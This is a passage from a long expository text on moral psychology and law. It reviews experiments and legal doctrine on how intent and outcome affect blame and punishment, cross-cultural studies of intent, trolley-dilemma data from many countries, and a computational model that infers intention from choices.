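In another pair of cases from Massachusetts, the brother with the worse intention faces the lighter sentence. Jon tries to shoot a rival through the heart and misses. His brother Matt only wants to frighten the rival with a shot over the shoulder, but hits him in the heart and kills him. Cushman and colleagues report that Jon could expect roughly five to ten years for attempted murder, while Matt would receive a mandatory life sentence for second-degree murder.

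Most people who judge the coffee story consider the failed poisoning worse than the accidental one. These sentences may not contradict that judgment, because the two accidents differ. The friend who mistakes poison for sugar may have done nothing careless, whereas Matt fires a gun close to somebody. He is more like the reckless driver in the leaf-pile story, whom most readers wanted to jail when she killed two children. People may well want to punish Matt severely without thinking that he deserves more punishment than Jon.

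### The Model Penal Code and ordinary judgment

Most crimes require both a forbidden act and a guilty state of mind, which lawyers call mens rea. In 1962 the American Law Institute, an association of lawyers, judges and scholars, published the Model Penal Code as a template for state legislatures. Most American states have adopted it or drawn heavily on it. The code divides guilty states of mind into four levels.

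Shen, Hoffman and colleagues (2011), in *Sorting Guilty Minds*, tested whether ordinary people recognize these levels and would punish them in the order the code assumes. They wrote 30 plots about a man named John, including one in which he leaves planks on a bicycle trail and two cyclists crash. Each plot had five versions, one for each level and one in which John was blameless. The versions of a plot were three sentences long and differed only in the middle sentence. The table shows how often 201 people matched a version to the right definition. They could consult the definitions as they read.

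| State of mind | Definition | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Purposeful | John's aim is to cause the result | 78% |
| Knowing | he is practically certain that he will cause it | 50% |
| Reckless | he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it | 40% |
| Negligent | he should be aware of such a risk but is not | 48% |
| Blameless | none of these | 88% |

At every level, participants did better than the 20% expected from guessing, but they often confused the middle levels. Shen and colleagues illustrate the difference between knowing and reckless with a hunter. If he shoots over someone's head at a bird and hits the person, he is reckless. If he shoots through the person to hit the bird, he acts knowingly, though he may not want anyone to die.

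Another 196 people read the stories without the definitions and rated how much John should be punished, from 0 to 9. For the same harm, they punished purposeful acts more than negligent ones, and negligent acts more than blameless ones. This held for harms ranging from spilled coffee to death, and ratings also rose with the severity of the harm. But knowing and reckless acts received significantly different punishments in only six of the 30 plots, and in one of those six, people punished the reckless act more. Giving people the definitions made little difference.

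The boundary matters to defendants. In Colorado, a knowing killing has carried 16 to 48 years in prison, while a reckless killing has carried two to six years or probation. Ginther, Shen and colleagues (2014), in *The Language of Mens Rea*, repeated the work with more than 1,600 people and clearer wording. The new wording helped participants recognize recklessness, but they still punished reckless and knowing acts alike, so confusion about the categories can't be the whole explanation. Many people apparently don't see much moral difference between being nearly certain of a harm and consciously risking it.

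The original wording may have made recklessness look worse. In some of the reckless versions, John "simply doesn't care" about the danger, or notices it and chooses to go ahead, whereas the knowing versions included only how certain he was. The chairman in Knobe's story also says that he doesn't care, and people judge him less harshly when he regrets the harm. Ginther and colleagues describe another experiment, by Pam Mueller, Lawrence Solan and John Darley, that suggests ordinary people have a broader idea of intent than the code does. In it, an employer sends a workman to do a repair that might electrocute him. Even when the employer thought the risk was only 3%, 35% of participants said that the employer had acted intentionally.

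The punishment ratings are strong evidence against outcome-only norms, because John causes the same harm in all five versions of a plot. They are weaker evidence against trace-based norms, because camera footage could often show whether John was careful or careless. But the footage might not show whether he left the planks on the trail to hurt cyclists or because he was in a hurry. Juries face the same difficulty. As Shen and colleagues note, no witness testifies that the defendant was aware of a substantial risk, so jurors have to infer that awareness from his actions and the circumstances.

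### Attempts, felony murder and strict liability

The law of attempts punishes people for harm they intended but didn't cause. If criminal law considered only outcomes, there would be no reason to imprison Jon, whose rival is unharmed. Legal codes differ on how much failure should reduce the sentence. Massachusetts treats Jon much more leniently than a murderer, while the Model Penal Code grades attempts as seriously as the completed crime, except for the gravest felonies.

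The felony murder rule, by contrast, can make a robber guilty of murder if somebody dies during the robbery, even if he neither wanted nor expected a death. The prosecution must prove that he intended to commit the robbery, but not that he had the intent murder normally requires. Two robbers with the same plan can therefore receive very different sentences if one robber's victim has a weak heart and dies.

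Strict liability goes further, allowing a court to convict with little or no proof of a guilty state of mind. Common examples in the United States are drunk driving, selling alcohol to a minor and statutory rape (sex with someone below the age of consent). A shopkeeper may be guilty even if the customer looked 30 and had a convincing fake identity card. Civil law has many similar rules. Kupfer and colleagues mention breaches of contract, defective products and dangerous animals. Many places once excused owners the first time their dog bit somebody, because they couldn't have known it was dangerous, but have since made owners liable for the first bite too.

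Lawmakers and scholars give several reasons for ignoring mental states:

- It can be hard to prove what someone knew. A seller can always claim to have believed that a customer was an adult.
- Investigating every driver's state of mind would cost more than a small traffic fine is worth.
- Strict rules encourage care among the people best placed to prevent harm, such as manufacturers and owners of dangerous animals.
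- Some victims, especially children, need extra protection.

None of these reasons implies that a careful shopkeeper deserves as much blame as one who knowingly sells whisky to a child. Kupfer and colleagues add that courts more often require proof of a guilty mind when the accused faces a long prison sentence or lasting stigma. Felony murder is an exception.

### Law as evidence about moral judgment

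Legislators may adopt a rule because it deters people or saves time in court, so a strict-liability law is poor evidence that anybody thinks intent is irrelevant. Massachusetts could likewise have practical reasons for punishing Peter and Hal differently, since a death is easy to prove, whereas a court would struggle to work out how close Hal came to killing someone. Experiments like the leaf-pile study are better evidence that outcomes affect people's own views about punishment, because the participants didn't have to deal with the practical problems of running a court.

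Laws that do consider intent need the same scrutiny. Shen and colleagues report that the Babylonians, Egyptians, Greeks and Romans all distinguished accidents from deliberate wrongs. Under Hammurabi's Code, a man who wounded another in a quarrel could swear he had not done so knowingly and pay for the physician. This agreement suggests that the distinction comes naturally to people, but lawmakers could also have adopted it because punishing unavoidable accidents deters very little. Kupfer and colleagues accept that moral intuitions may have shaped the law, that lawmakers and ordinary people may face similar difficulties in finding out what someone intended, or that both may be true.

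Cases where practical reasons and moral judgment conflict are more informative. Researchers could tell people that the shopkeeper certainly believed the customer was an adult, which removes the problem of proof, and then ask them to sentence him. If people wanted to let him off, the strict rule would probably exist more for convenience than because people believe he deserves punishment.

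## Evidence across cultures

Most participants in the experiments so far lived in North America or Europe, so the results could reflect Western custom more than human psychology. *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions* (Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues, 2016) compared the judgments of 322 people in ten societies on six continents. Eight were small traditional societies of hunter-gatherers, herders or farmers, and the other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a rural community in Ukraine.

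Each participant heard four stories about a man doing something wrong, one each about striking somebody in the face, taking somebody else's bag, poisoning a well and eating a forbidden food. The man acted on purpose in one story and by accident in another. The other two didn't mention his intention, but gave him either a motive, such as seeing valuables in the bag, or a reason not to do it. Participants rated how bad the act was, whether the man deserved punishment or reward, and what others would think of him. Motives affected the ratings about as much as stated intentions did, so the researchers grouped intentional and motivated acts as "high intent" and the rest as "low intent".

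Overall, high intent made the odds of a judgment one step harsher on the five-point scale five times as high. The last column of the table converts these odds into percentages. It shows how many people would give the high-intent act at least a certain harsh rating if half of people gave the low-intent act at least that rating.

| Wrong | High intent multiplies the odds by | Instead of 50% |
|---|---|---|
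| Theft | 20 | 95% |
| Poisoning a well | 7 | 88% |
| Eating a forbidden food | 1.5 | 60% |
| All four together | 5 | 83% |

The effect for forbidden food was not quite statistically significant (p = .055), but some participants barely minded the act. People in Los Angeles, for instance, were neutral about eating dog meat even on purpose, so they had no blame to reduce when someone ate it by mistake.

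Intent mattered most in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa. It had no significant overall effect on Yasawa, an island in Fiji, or among the Himba, herders in Namibia. In these two societies and among the Hadza of Tanzania, it made little or no difference to judgments of theft and poisoning. These details are less certain than the overall result, because on average only about 16 people in each society judged each combination of wrong and level of intent.

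Barrett and colleagues distinguish two versions of the claim that intent matters everywhere. Their data contradict the strong version, that people in all societies consider an agent's reasons in most moral judgments, especially about harm. The weak version is only that reasons play some part in every society. The researchers think their data support it, largely because of a second set of stories.

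### Which excuses people accept

In the second set, a man always strikes somebody deliberately, but most of the stories give him a possible excuse.

| Why he strikes | How people judged him |
|---|---|
| The other man is attacking him | close to neutral in nearly every society |
| The other man is blocking the way to a bucket he needs to put out a fire | close to neutral in nearly every society |
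| He wrongly thinks he is stepping into a real fight | much less harshly in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, no less harshly on Yasawa |
| He has a history of mental illness | much less harshly in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, no less harshly on Yasawa |
| He believes that hitting weak people is good for them | as harshly as with no excuse, in every society |

Barrett and colleagues write that every society accepted self-defence and the fire as excuses. However, *Kinship intensity and the use of mental states in moral judgment* (Curtin, Barrett and colleagues, 2020) reports that nobody collected these data from the Himba, so the claim covers nine societies. Participants in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa even praised self-defence.

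The victim is punched in every story, so an outcome-only norm would condemn a man who fought off an attacker as severely as any other. People on Yasawa and in Los Angeles condemned him less severely. But the excuses that reduced blame on Yasawa involved visible events, an attack and a fire. A mistaken belief and a mental illness are much harder to see, and they made no difference there. A trace-based norm might therefore match the Yasawans' answers fairly well. The acceptance of self-defence is good evidence that people everywhere consider more than the injury, but weaker evidence that they consider the mental state of the person who caused it.

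### Did everyone understand the questions alike?

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier found these results fascinating, but his colleague Dan Sperber, in *How not to combine ethnography and experiments* (2016), doubted that words such as "bad", "on purpose" and "punish" mean nearly the same thing in ten languages. He also suspected that the Yasawans hadn't made the judgments the researchers wanted. The Yasawans rated all four wrongs about equally mildly, and Sperber suggested they may have thought the proper way to answer was to point to the middle of the scale.

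Local knowledge might also change how people interpret a story. The theft in the story takes place among strangers, but nearly everyone on Yasawa knows everyone else. Sperber cites earlier fieldwork in which villagers found it more acceptable to steal from expensive tourist resorts than from one another. He would have preferred anthropologists to first find out which harms people in each society judge differently when accidental, and then design experiments.

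Clark Barrett replied that experienced ethnographers had helped to write and translate the stories. People who called an act bad also tended to say that the man deserved punishment and would lose his reputation, which suggests that they meant "bad" in a moral sense. But Barrett accepted that some or even all of the variation might arise because people interpreted the stories differently. Thom Scott-Phillips, another participant in the exchange, asked how the paper could then conclude that moral judgments themselves vary.

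Sperber's suggestion about the middle of the scale can't be the whole explanation, because the Yasawans did judge self-defence and the fire more leniently than an unprovoked punch. His broader objection is harder to answer, because people on Yasawa may suspect that a man who "mistakes" somebody's bag for his own is lying, and condemn him for his intentions despite what the story says.

### Yasawans, Indo-Fijians and North Americans

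Anthropologists have reported that people in many Pacific societies think it impossible or improper to know what is in someone else's mind. They call these beliefs opacity of mind. Among the Bosavi of Papua New Guinea, for example, adults correct children who mention somebody's feelings and tell them to describe what they can see, such as crying, instead of sadness.

*Weighing Outcome vs. Intent Across Societies* (McNamara, Willard and colleagues, 2019) tested whether such beliefs affect moral judgment. It compared 151 indigenous Fijians on Yasawa, who hold these beliefs, with 219 Fijians of Indian descent, who don't, and with 561 Canadians and Americans. Both Fijian groups rely heavily on family and community and live under the same government, so neither factor can easily explain a difference between them.

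The stories covered the same four combinations of intent and outcome as the one about Grace and the coffee. Participants rated each act from −2 to +2. The table shows how much a bad intention and a bad outcome each lowered the average rating, calculated from the differences between the four cases that McNamara and colleagues report.

| Group | Badness: bad intent | Badness: bad outcome | Punishment: bad intent | Punishment: bad outcome |
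|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yasawans | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Indo-Fijians | 1.67 | 0.82 | 1.23 | 0.68 |
| North Americans | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.14 |

When Indo-Fijians and North Americans judged how bad an act was, bad intent had about twice the effect of a bad outcome. Yasawans gave the outcome somewhat more weight than the intention, and they judged accidents slightly worse than failed attempts. The difference was 0.20 points for badness and 0.15 for punishment, both barely distinguishable from zero. Comparing the effects of intent and outcome within a group is safer than comparing the size of either effect across groups, because people in different places may use the rating scale differently.

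Even on Yasawa, a bad intention had about 70% as much effect as a bad outcome. McNamara and colleagues' larger sample corrects the impression from 2016 that intent doesn't matter there. It also weakens Sperber's objection, since these Yasawans clearly distinguished between the four cases. Among North Americans, the outcome affected judgments of punishment less than judgments of badness, the opposite of what Cushman found, perhaps because half of the punishment scale concerns rewards.

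The researchers also asked whether the person had acted on purpose. Yasawans rated accidents about halfway between deliberate and accidental, more than a point from the other groups' ratings. McNamara and colleagues mention that people on Yasawa believe in sorcery and may suspect hidden reasons behind apparent accidents. Some of the Yasawans' harshness could therefore come from doubting that the acts were accidental.

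In a second experiment, 72 Yasawans and 132 Canadian students first listed either thoughts or actions that God would or wouldn't want from them. Yasawans who had listed thoughts rated failed attempts 0.76 points worse and 0.97 points more deserving of punishment than those who had listed actions. Listing thoughts didn't significantly change Yasawans' ratings of accidents or the Canadians' ratings. McNamara and colleagues conclude that Yasawans can judge by intent but don't usually have other people's thoughts in mind when they judge.

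But the task may have both drawn attention to thoughts and suggested that a bad thought deserves punishment even if nothing comes of it, because participants also said whether God could reward or punish them for their thoughts. Everyone listed either thoughts or actions before each judgment, so the experiment can't show how Yasawans would have answered without a prompt.

### Kinship and strict liability

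Curtin and colleagues propose that intent matters less where kinship organizes most of social life. Suppose a man from one clan kills a man from another. His clan is sure it was an accident, the victim's clan is sure it was murder, and everyone who might judge the case is allied with one side. Both clans can agree that the death occurred, so a custom of demanding the same compensation whether or not it was intended may prevent a feud that an argument about intent would start.

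They also argue that people bound to their relatives for life have less use for information about intent, because they can't choose new partners and can predict behavior from each person's obligations. People who regularly deal with strangers need that information to decide whom to trust.

To test the idea, Curtin and colleagues scored each of the ten societies in the 2016 study on nine practices, including cousin marriage, clans, polygamy and shared ownership of land. The coders didn't know how people in each society had judged the stories. The gap between judgments of high-intent and low-intent acts was smaller in societies with more intensive kinship. For each standard deviation of kinship intensity, the gap shrank by 0.53 standard deviations for theft, 0.30 for striking somebody and 0.22 for poisoning. The gap for forbidden food didn't clearly change. Excuses also made less difference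 where kinship was more intensive.

These figures are less precise than they look. The statistical model included differences between societies in how harshly they judge overall, but no differences in the effect of intent except those due to kinship. The margins of error are therefore too narrow, because they were calculated as if each of the 321 people were separate evidence for a pattern across just ten societies. The societies with the weakest kinship were also the two Western ones, which differ from the rest in schooling, wealth, law and much else.

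Some societies support the theory better than others. Yasawa and the Sursurunga of Papua New Guinea had the most intensive kinship. The gap between judgments of high-intent and low-intent acts was only 0.08 standard deviations on Yasawa, compared with 1.35 in Los Angeles and 1.80 in Storozhnitsa. Curtin and colleagues write that the Sursurunga also judged both kinds of act "similarly harshly", but the gap they report is 0.85, a large effect by the usual convention.

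Curtin and colleagues also searched written descriptions of 146 societies for customs of strict liability. Among the Nivkh of eastern Siberia, a victim's clan was expected to avenge even an unintentional killing. The descriptions had enough information to classify only 38 societies. Strict liability was clearly present in 16 of them, absent in 12 and intermediate in 10. It was somewhat more common where kinship was intensive, but the estimate was too uncertain to support the theory (odds ratio 1.40, 95% CI 0.66 to 3.2).

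Three quarters of the strict liability cases involved a death, and a rule requiring compensation for a death may not reflect a moral judgment, because a family that has lost a worker needs support whether or not the killing was intentional. Americans also distinguish compensation from moral judgment when they think accident victims should be compensated but reserve punitive damages for outrageous conduct.

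### Differences between cultures and between situations

Barrett and Saxe (2021), in *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, argue that people in every known society consider mental states in some situations and disregard them in others. In Madagascar, many people believe that incest causes crops to fail and children to die, whether or not the couple knew they were related. Yet the same people distinguish between breaking a neighbour's bucket by accident, which calls for an apology and a replacement, and breaking it on purpose, which leads to a village assembly and a penalty.

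The Ku Waru of highland Papua New Guinea say that minds are opaque, and in legal disputes they argue that only God knows why somebody committed an offence. But the anthropologist Alan Rumsey found that Ku Waru parents and children talk about lying and deceit much more than North American families do. He concludes that people remind one another that minds are opaque because they distrust what others say about their own intentions. On this reading, the Ku Waru care about intent but require strong proof of it.

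Western adults also sometimes disregard intent. Americans without legal training give it less weight when someone breaks a law with an arbitrary threshold, such as a speed limit, than when someone drives recklessly.

Barrett and Saxe's examples are persuasive, but their statistical argument from the 2016 data is weaker. They point out that the largest interaction in the data was between society and type of wrong, but that interaction concerns how bad people in each society consider theft or poisoning, not how much intent matters to them. The effect of intent varied about as much between societies (a variance of 0.26) as between types of wrong (0.25). The variance between societies implies that high intent would multiply the odds of a harsher judgment by a factor of about 2 to 14 in most societies like these.

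Apparent differences between cultures in how much intent matters may also come from different standards of care. Barrett and Saxe suggest that people who depend on scarce water may think it reckless to put anything into a well. They would then blame a man who accidentally poisoned one for being careless, just as readers of the leaf-pile story blamed the driver for her carelessness.

### Trolley dilemmas in 42 countries

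Trolley dilemmas avoid some of these problems, because the cases differ in visible ways and end with the same number of deaths. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, collected answers from 70,000 visitors to the Moral Machine website. Each visitor saw Switch, Loop and Footbridge in random order, with pictures and a short text, and chose what "the man in blue" should do.

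On average across countries, 81% chose to sacrifice one person in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. Support fell in that order in all 42 countries. No norm based only on outcomes can explain this decline, although a norm of saving the most lives is consistent with the average majority for sacrifice in each case.

The gap between Switch and Loop is relevant to the dispute about harm as a means, because neither case involves a push. Smaller studies often found that using somebody as a means has little or no effect when nobody pushes, whereas the gap here was small but similar in every country with a large sample. Comparing Loop with Man-in-Front is a cleaner test, because the looping track, which Switch lacks, might itself make people less confident that the five will survive.

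*Many Labs 2*, the replication project that also repeated the chairman experiment, included the same three dilemmas in 19 countries. Awad and colleagues summarize the results:

| Switch compared with Loop | Countries | Typical number of people per dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| significantly more acceptable | 11 | 149 |
| more acceptable, but not significantly | 6 | 59 |
| less acceptable, but not significantly | 2 | 39 |

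The difference between Loop and Footbridge was significant in 16 of the 19 countries. The three exceptions had the smallest samples, as one would expect if the same modest difference existed everywhere.

Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, repeated Greene and colleagues' experiments on personal force in 45 countries. Personal force affected judgments in the Western, Eastern and Southern groups of countries. In the Western group, the researchers also confirmed that personal force interacts with the victim's role in the plan. In the other two groups, the evidence for this interaction depended on which participants they excluded. This doesn't rule out the interaction there, but it is too early to conclude that people everywhere have a special reaction to pushing somebody as a means.

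The level of approval varied far more than the ranking of the cases. Half of Awad and colleagues' participants would push the man in Footbridge, whereas only 11% of Hauser and colleagues' participants thought it permissible. The studies differed in both their questions and their participants. Of the roughly 20,000 visitors who answered a survey about themselves, 75% were men, 75% were under 32 and 73% had been to college. Awad and colleagues cite evidence that people born after 1990 are much more willing than older generations to accept such sacrifices.

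A self-selected sample is less of a problem for the order of the three cases, because the same people judged all of them. It is a serious problem for comparing countries, since the website may attract different kinds of people in different places. Comparing countries is also harder because the site's ten languages did not include Italian, Polish, Turkish or Vietnamese, so many participants in Italy, Poland, Turkey and Vietnam must have read the dilemmas in a foreign language.

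These problems also affect Awad and colleagues' explanation for the differences between countries. They found more approval of sacrifice in countries with high relational mobility, where people can easily form new relationships and leave old ones (r = .67 for Switch and .64 for Footbridge). They suggest that people who approve of sacrifice seem less trustworthy, which does more harm to those who can't easily find new friends. The correlation is based on 23 countries, and about six in Asia contribute most to it. Bago and colleagues found no strong link between judgments of the dilemmas and how collectivist or individualist people were, although these traits aren't the same as relational mobility.

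### Weighing the costs and benefits of reading minds

Kupfer and colleagues try to explain the variation between cultures, situations and individuals with the single principle that people consider an offender's mental state when the expected benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Working out what somebody intended takes effort, may give the wrong answer and can cause a quarrel. But it helps people choose reliable partners, keep valuable ones and earn a reputation for fairness. In this account, the benefits and drawbacks affect both how much evidence of intent people look for and how much weight they give it. Intent should therefore matter less when people are distracted, when they can't change partners, or when the harm is so serious that deterrence takes priority.

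The experiments with distracted adults fit this account, and the pattern for kinship fits it more loosely. The cross-cultural stories are a less direct test because they state the intention outright, or at least supply a motive, so listeners need almost no effort to work it out. To explain why Yasawans still gave intent less weight, Kupfer and colleagues need to assume that people carry over habits or norms from ordinary life, where intentions are harder to discover. McNamara and colleagues' second experiment is consistent with such a habit, since a short task was enough to change the Yasawans' judgments.

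The prediction about serious harm gets mixed support. Participants in the ten societies thought poisoning the well did the most damage, followed by theft, hitting someone and eating forbidden food. Intent mattered less for poisoning than for theft, as the account predicts, but it mattered least for eating forbidden food, which participants considered least damaging. Disgust might explain the exception if people judge impure acts regardless of intent. Kupfer and colleagues reject that explanation. They cite newer research in Iran, where purity is an important moral value, in which mental states affected judgments of disgusting acts as much as judgments of harmful ones.

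Indo-Fijians fit the account least well. They depend on relatives much as Yasawans do, so judging intent should also benefit them little, yet they gave intent about twice the weight of the outcome. McNamara and colleagues mention that Indo-Fijians maintain their social ranks partly through a reputation for goodness, which requires close attention to what others think. That would be a benefit, but nobody predicted it beforehand. The account can fit almost any result until researchers measure costs and benefits separately from the judgments they are meant to explain. A better test would let people pay a small sum to learn what an offender had intended, and vary whether they could choose to avoid that person afterwards.

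## How far a norm based only on outcomes would miss human verdicts

An outcome-only norm must give the same verdict to every case with the same outcome, but some verdicts come closer to human judgment than others. A standard measure of the gap is squared error, the average of the squared differences between the norm's verdicts and people's. Suppose people rate one fatal act 6 out of 7 for wrongness and another 2. A norm that rates both acts 4 is off by 2 on each, so its squared error is 4. Rating both 5 would raise the squared error to 5. Squared error is always lowest when the norm's verdict is the average of people's verdicts on the cases that share an outcome.

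In a balanced experiment like the welding study, the harmful and harmless versions contain the same mixture of beliefs and desires, so their average verdicts differ only by the outcome's average effect (its main effect). The outcome's share of the variability in Cushman's data, 3% for wrongness and 22% for blame, is therefore the most that any outcome-only norm could account for. Compared with giving every story the same verdict, even the best such norm would reduce the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) by only about 1.5% for wrongness and 12% for blame.

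The ceiling for a norm based only on outcomes is higher among people who give intent less weight. If the effects of intent and outcome simply add up, those that McNamara and colleagues measured imply a ceiling of about 68% for Yasawans' judgments of how bad an act was, compared with 19% for both Indo-Fijians and North Americans.

### When intent and harm go together

The welding study keeps intent and outcome unrelated, but in ordinary life they are often correlated, because people who try to hurt someone are more likely to succeed than people who aren't trying are to do it by accident. A norm that condemns harmful outcomes will therefore often condemn people who meant harm. A simple model shows how much closer this correlation brings the norm's verdicts to human ones.

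Let J be people's verdict on an act, with higher numbers meaning harsher verdicts. Let I be 1 if the agent both expected and wanted harm, and 0 if the agent did neither. Let O be 1 if harm occurred and 0 if it didn't. If the effects of intent and harm add up, then

J = aI + bO,

where a is how much bad intent worsens the verdict and b is how much harm does. Suppose that half of all acts are ill-intentioned, half cause harm, and the correlation between the two is r. A correlation of 0 means that intent and harm are unrelated, and 1 means that they always occur together.

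When harm occurs, the chance that the agent intended it is (1 + r)/2, so the average verdict is a(1 + r)/2 + b. When no harm occurs, the average verdict is a(1 − r)/2. The best outcome-only norm uses these two averages, which differ by b + ar. The b is for the harm itself, and the ar is for the bad intent that tends to accompany it. The norm explains this share of the variability in J:

(b + ar)² / (a² + b² + 2abr)

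Cushman's results give rough values for a and b. In a balanced experiment, a factor's share of the variability is proportional to the square of its effect, so the square roots of the shares give the effects' relative sizes. If belief and desire always coincide, their effects add, so for wrongness a is √0.62 + √0.21, or about 1.25, and b is √0.03, or about 0.17. For blame, a is about 1.07 and b about 0.47. The table shows how much of the variability the best outcome-only norm would explain.

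| Correlation (r) | Cases where intent and harm match | Wrongness | Blame | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2% | 16% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 35% | 54% | 51% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 71% | 81% | 80% |

These figures are only illustrative, because the values of r are invented. The model leaves out people who expect a harm they don't want or want one they don't expect, and it ignores interactions and random error. It also assumes that intent and harm affect judgment as much in ordinary life as in Cushman's stories. The top row is lower than Cushman's 3%, 22% and 20% mainly because intent makes a bigger difference when belief and desire change together.

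The formula also holds when bad intent and harm are both rare, provided they are equally common. Suppose ten acts in a thousand cause harm and ten are ill-intentioned, but only two are both. Most of the harm is then accidental, r is about 0.19, and the norm would explain about 10% of the variability in judgments of wrongness and 29% in judgments of blame. How well an outcome-only norm performs therefore depends heavily on how much of the harm is deliberate.

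Even when the norm performs well overall, it makes large errors on accidents and failed attempts. At r = 0.8, a hundred typical acts would include 45 intentional harms, 45 neutral acts, five accidents and five failed attempts. The norm's verdicts differ from people's by 0.1a in the 90 cases where intent and harm match, and by 0.9a in the other ten, which account for 90% of its squared error. Its verdicts are also harsher for accidents than for failed attempts, whereas people judge failed attempts more harshly whenever a is larger than b.

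Young and Saxe's participants rated intentional harm 6.68 out of 7 for wrongness and accidental harm 2.05. A norm based only on outcomes would have to give both the same rating. If nine in ten such harms were intentional, the best single rating would be about 6.2, which is about half a point too lenient on the people who meant to cause harm and more than four points too harsh on those who didn't.

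A norm chosen to fit ordinary cases could therefore do very badly on unusual ones. Suppose someone worked out the best two verdicts from cases with r = 0.8 and then applied them to balanced stories, half of which are accidents or failed attempts. Compared with giving every story the same average verdict regardless of outcome, this would make the squared error about 1.6 times as large for wrongness and 1.4 times as large for blame. Testing the norm only on typical cases would not reveal this.

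### One verdict for two trolley cases

The number of deaths doesn't vary between the trolley cases, so an outcome-only norm must predict the same approval rate for both cases in a pair. Feltz and May give 85% and 12% as examples of how many people approve in Switch and Footbridge. The best single prediction is 48.5%, halfway between them, which misses each figure by 36.5 percentage points. For Man-in-Front and Loop, where Hauser and colleagues found 72% and 56% approval, the best prediction is 64%, which misses each by 8 points. In the experiments that found no difference between these two cases, an outcome-only norm could match both figures exactly.

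The Moral Machine answers fall between these extremes. Average support for sacrifice was 81% in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge, so a single prediction of 68% for all three would be off by 13, 4 and 17 points.

The comparison changes if the norm must give a yes-or-no verdict instead of predicting a percentage. Permitting the act in both Switch and Footbridge goes against the judgment of 15% of people in the first case and 88% in the second. Forbidding it in both goes against 85% and 12%, so either verdict conflicts with a large majority in one of the cases. Permitting the act in both Man-in-Front and Loop matches the majority each time, so distinguishing between those two cases would not improve a yes-or-no norm. When nobody pushes, using someone as a means changes the average judgment but usually not the majority verdict.

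### What the visible events can reveal

A trace-based norm can distinguish many cases that an outcome-only norm can't. A norm that treats pushing as worse could match people's verdicts on Switch and Footbridge. Distinguishing Loop from Man-in-Front is harder because it requires calculating from the track layout whether the train would have stopped without the man.

The advantage of a trace-based norm over an outcome-only norm depends on what varies between cases. In the first welding experiments, the films would differ only in whether the partner burns his hand, so a trace-based norm could do no better. In the later experiment, where he always gets burned, a film would show whether Jenny caused it. That would help the norm predict blame much more than wrongness, which depended mostly on her beliefs and desires. Cushman also found that Jenny's beliefs affected blame and punishment more when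 she caused the burn than when she didn't. This interaction accounted for 5% of the variability in each, so a formula that only adds up intent and causation would be slightly wrong here.

Some morally relevant differences are invisible even in a short, simple scene. Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018) describe somebody who raises a hand and hits a person who has just stood up. The movement could be an attack or an eager attempt to answer a question. Moral judgments can also depend on the victim's state of mind. Kupfer and colleagues mention consent, which may have been given long before the filmed events or may exist only in the victim's mind.

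A longer record of events usually helps, but it can also mislead. Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence*, discusses an example by the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. Thinking about the plan upsets him so much that he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis didn't mean to run anybody over. Footage of the crash alone might look like an accident, but adding footage of his preparations would make it look like murder.

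### A model that infers intention from choices

*Moral dynamics* (Sosa, Ullman and colleagues, 2021) points out that most experiments in moral psychology tell participants what the agent thought. To study how people judge when they have to infer intent, *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) presents a computer model that infers an agent's intention from their choice.

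The model represents the agent's decision as an influence diagram, a network that links possible actions to their effects and to how much the agent values those effects. It finds the plan that gives the agent the most value, then identifies the intended effects by removing parts of the diagram and checking whether the best plan changes. In Switch, Denise would still turn the train if the one man's death were removed from the diagram, so his death is a side effect. She would not turn it if the five people were removed, so she intends to save them. In Loop, Ned's plan depends on hitting the man but not on killing him. The model therefore classifies the collision as intended and the death as unintended, which is one of the answers philosophers have given.

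An observer usually doesn't know what the agent values. The model starts with probabilities for what the agent might value, including a small probability that the agent wants to kill somebody, and updates them based on the agent's choice. Suppose Hank diverts a train from one stranger towards two. A desire to save lives explains this poorly, so the model assigns a higher probability to his wanting to kill the two. If the one person is his brother, family loyalty explains the choice, and the model assigns a lower probability to malice than it would if all three were strangers.

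Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues asked 100 people about 11 such cases, in which one, two or five strangers or Hank's brother stood on each track. Participants said whether throwing the switch was permissible, what Hank intended and whether he valued loved ones above others. The model predicted permissibility by giving 80% of the weight to inferred intention and 20% to the numbers of lives saved and lost. Its predictions correlated with people's average answers at R = 0.97. The researchers also plotted predictions based only on the numbers of lives, but reported no correlation for them.

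That version would make an obvious mistake by treating Hank's brother as just another life. Participants found killing the brother less permissible than killing a stranger when the number of people saved was the same. An outcome-only norm could correct the mistake by considering who dies as well as how many. Such a norm would have more difficulty with Kleiman-Weiner's later experiments, which also covered agents who left the switch alone. With one stranger on each track, one person dies whatever the agent does, but participants judged leaving the switch alone more permissible than throwing it.

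The later work gives a clearer comparison with a model that doesn't infer intention. Across three studies, 645 people judged 58 versions of the trolley problem. In one study, throwing a first switch sent the train away from one person and towards two or five others, and a second switch could then send it down an empty track. Participants knew the chance that the second switch was broken, but the stories ended before the train arrived. They still judged whether throwing the first switch was permissible, and they relied on whether the agent probably meant to throw the second. An outcome-only norm can't be applied to the versions where the second switch might or might not work, because they have no actual outcome.

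In another study, the agent owned the train company, and a machine worth over $20 million stood on one of the tracks. When he diverted the train towards five people, saving one person and the machine, participants inferred that he had acted selfishly, to save the machine. But the machine had only a subtle effect on their judgments of permissibility.

Kleiman-Weiner compared the intention model with a "cue-based" model, which calculates each answer directly from features such as the number of people on each track, the position of the brother or the machine, and whether the agent threw the switch. To see how well the models predicted new cases, he split the data in half 100 times, each time fitting both models to one half and testing them on the other.

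| Model | Adjustable numbers | Correlation with the other half of the data |
|---|---|---|
| infers intention | 4 | 0.94 |
| uses visible features directly | 96 | 0.71 |

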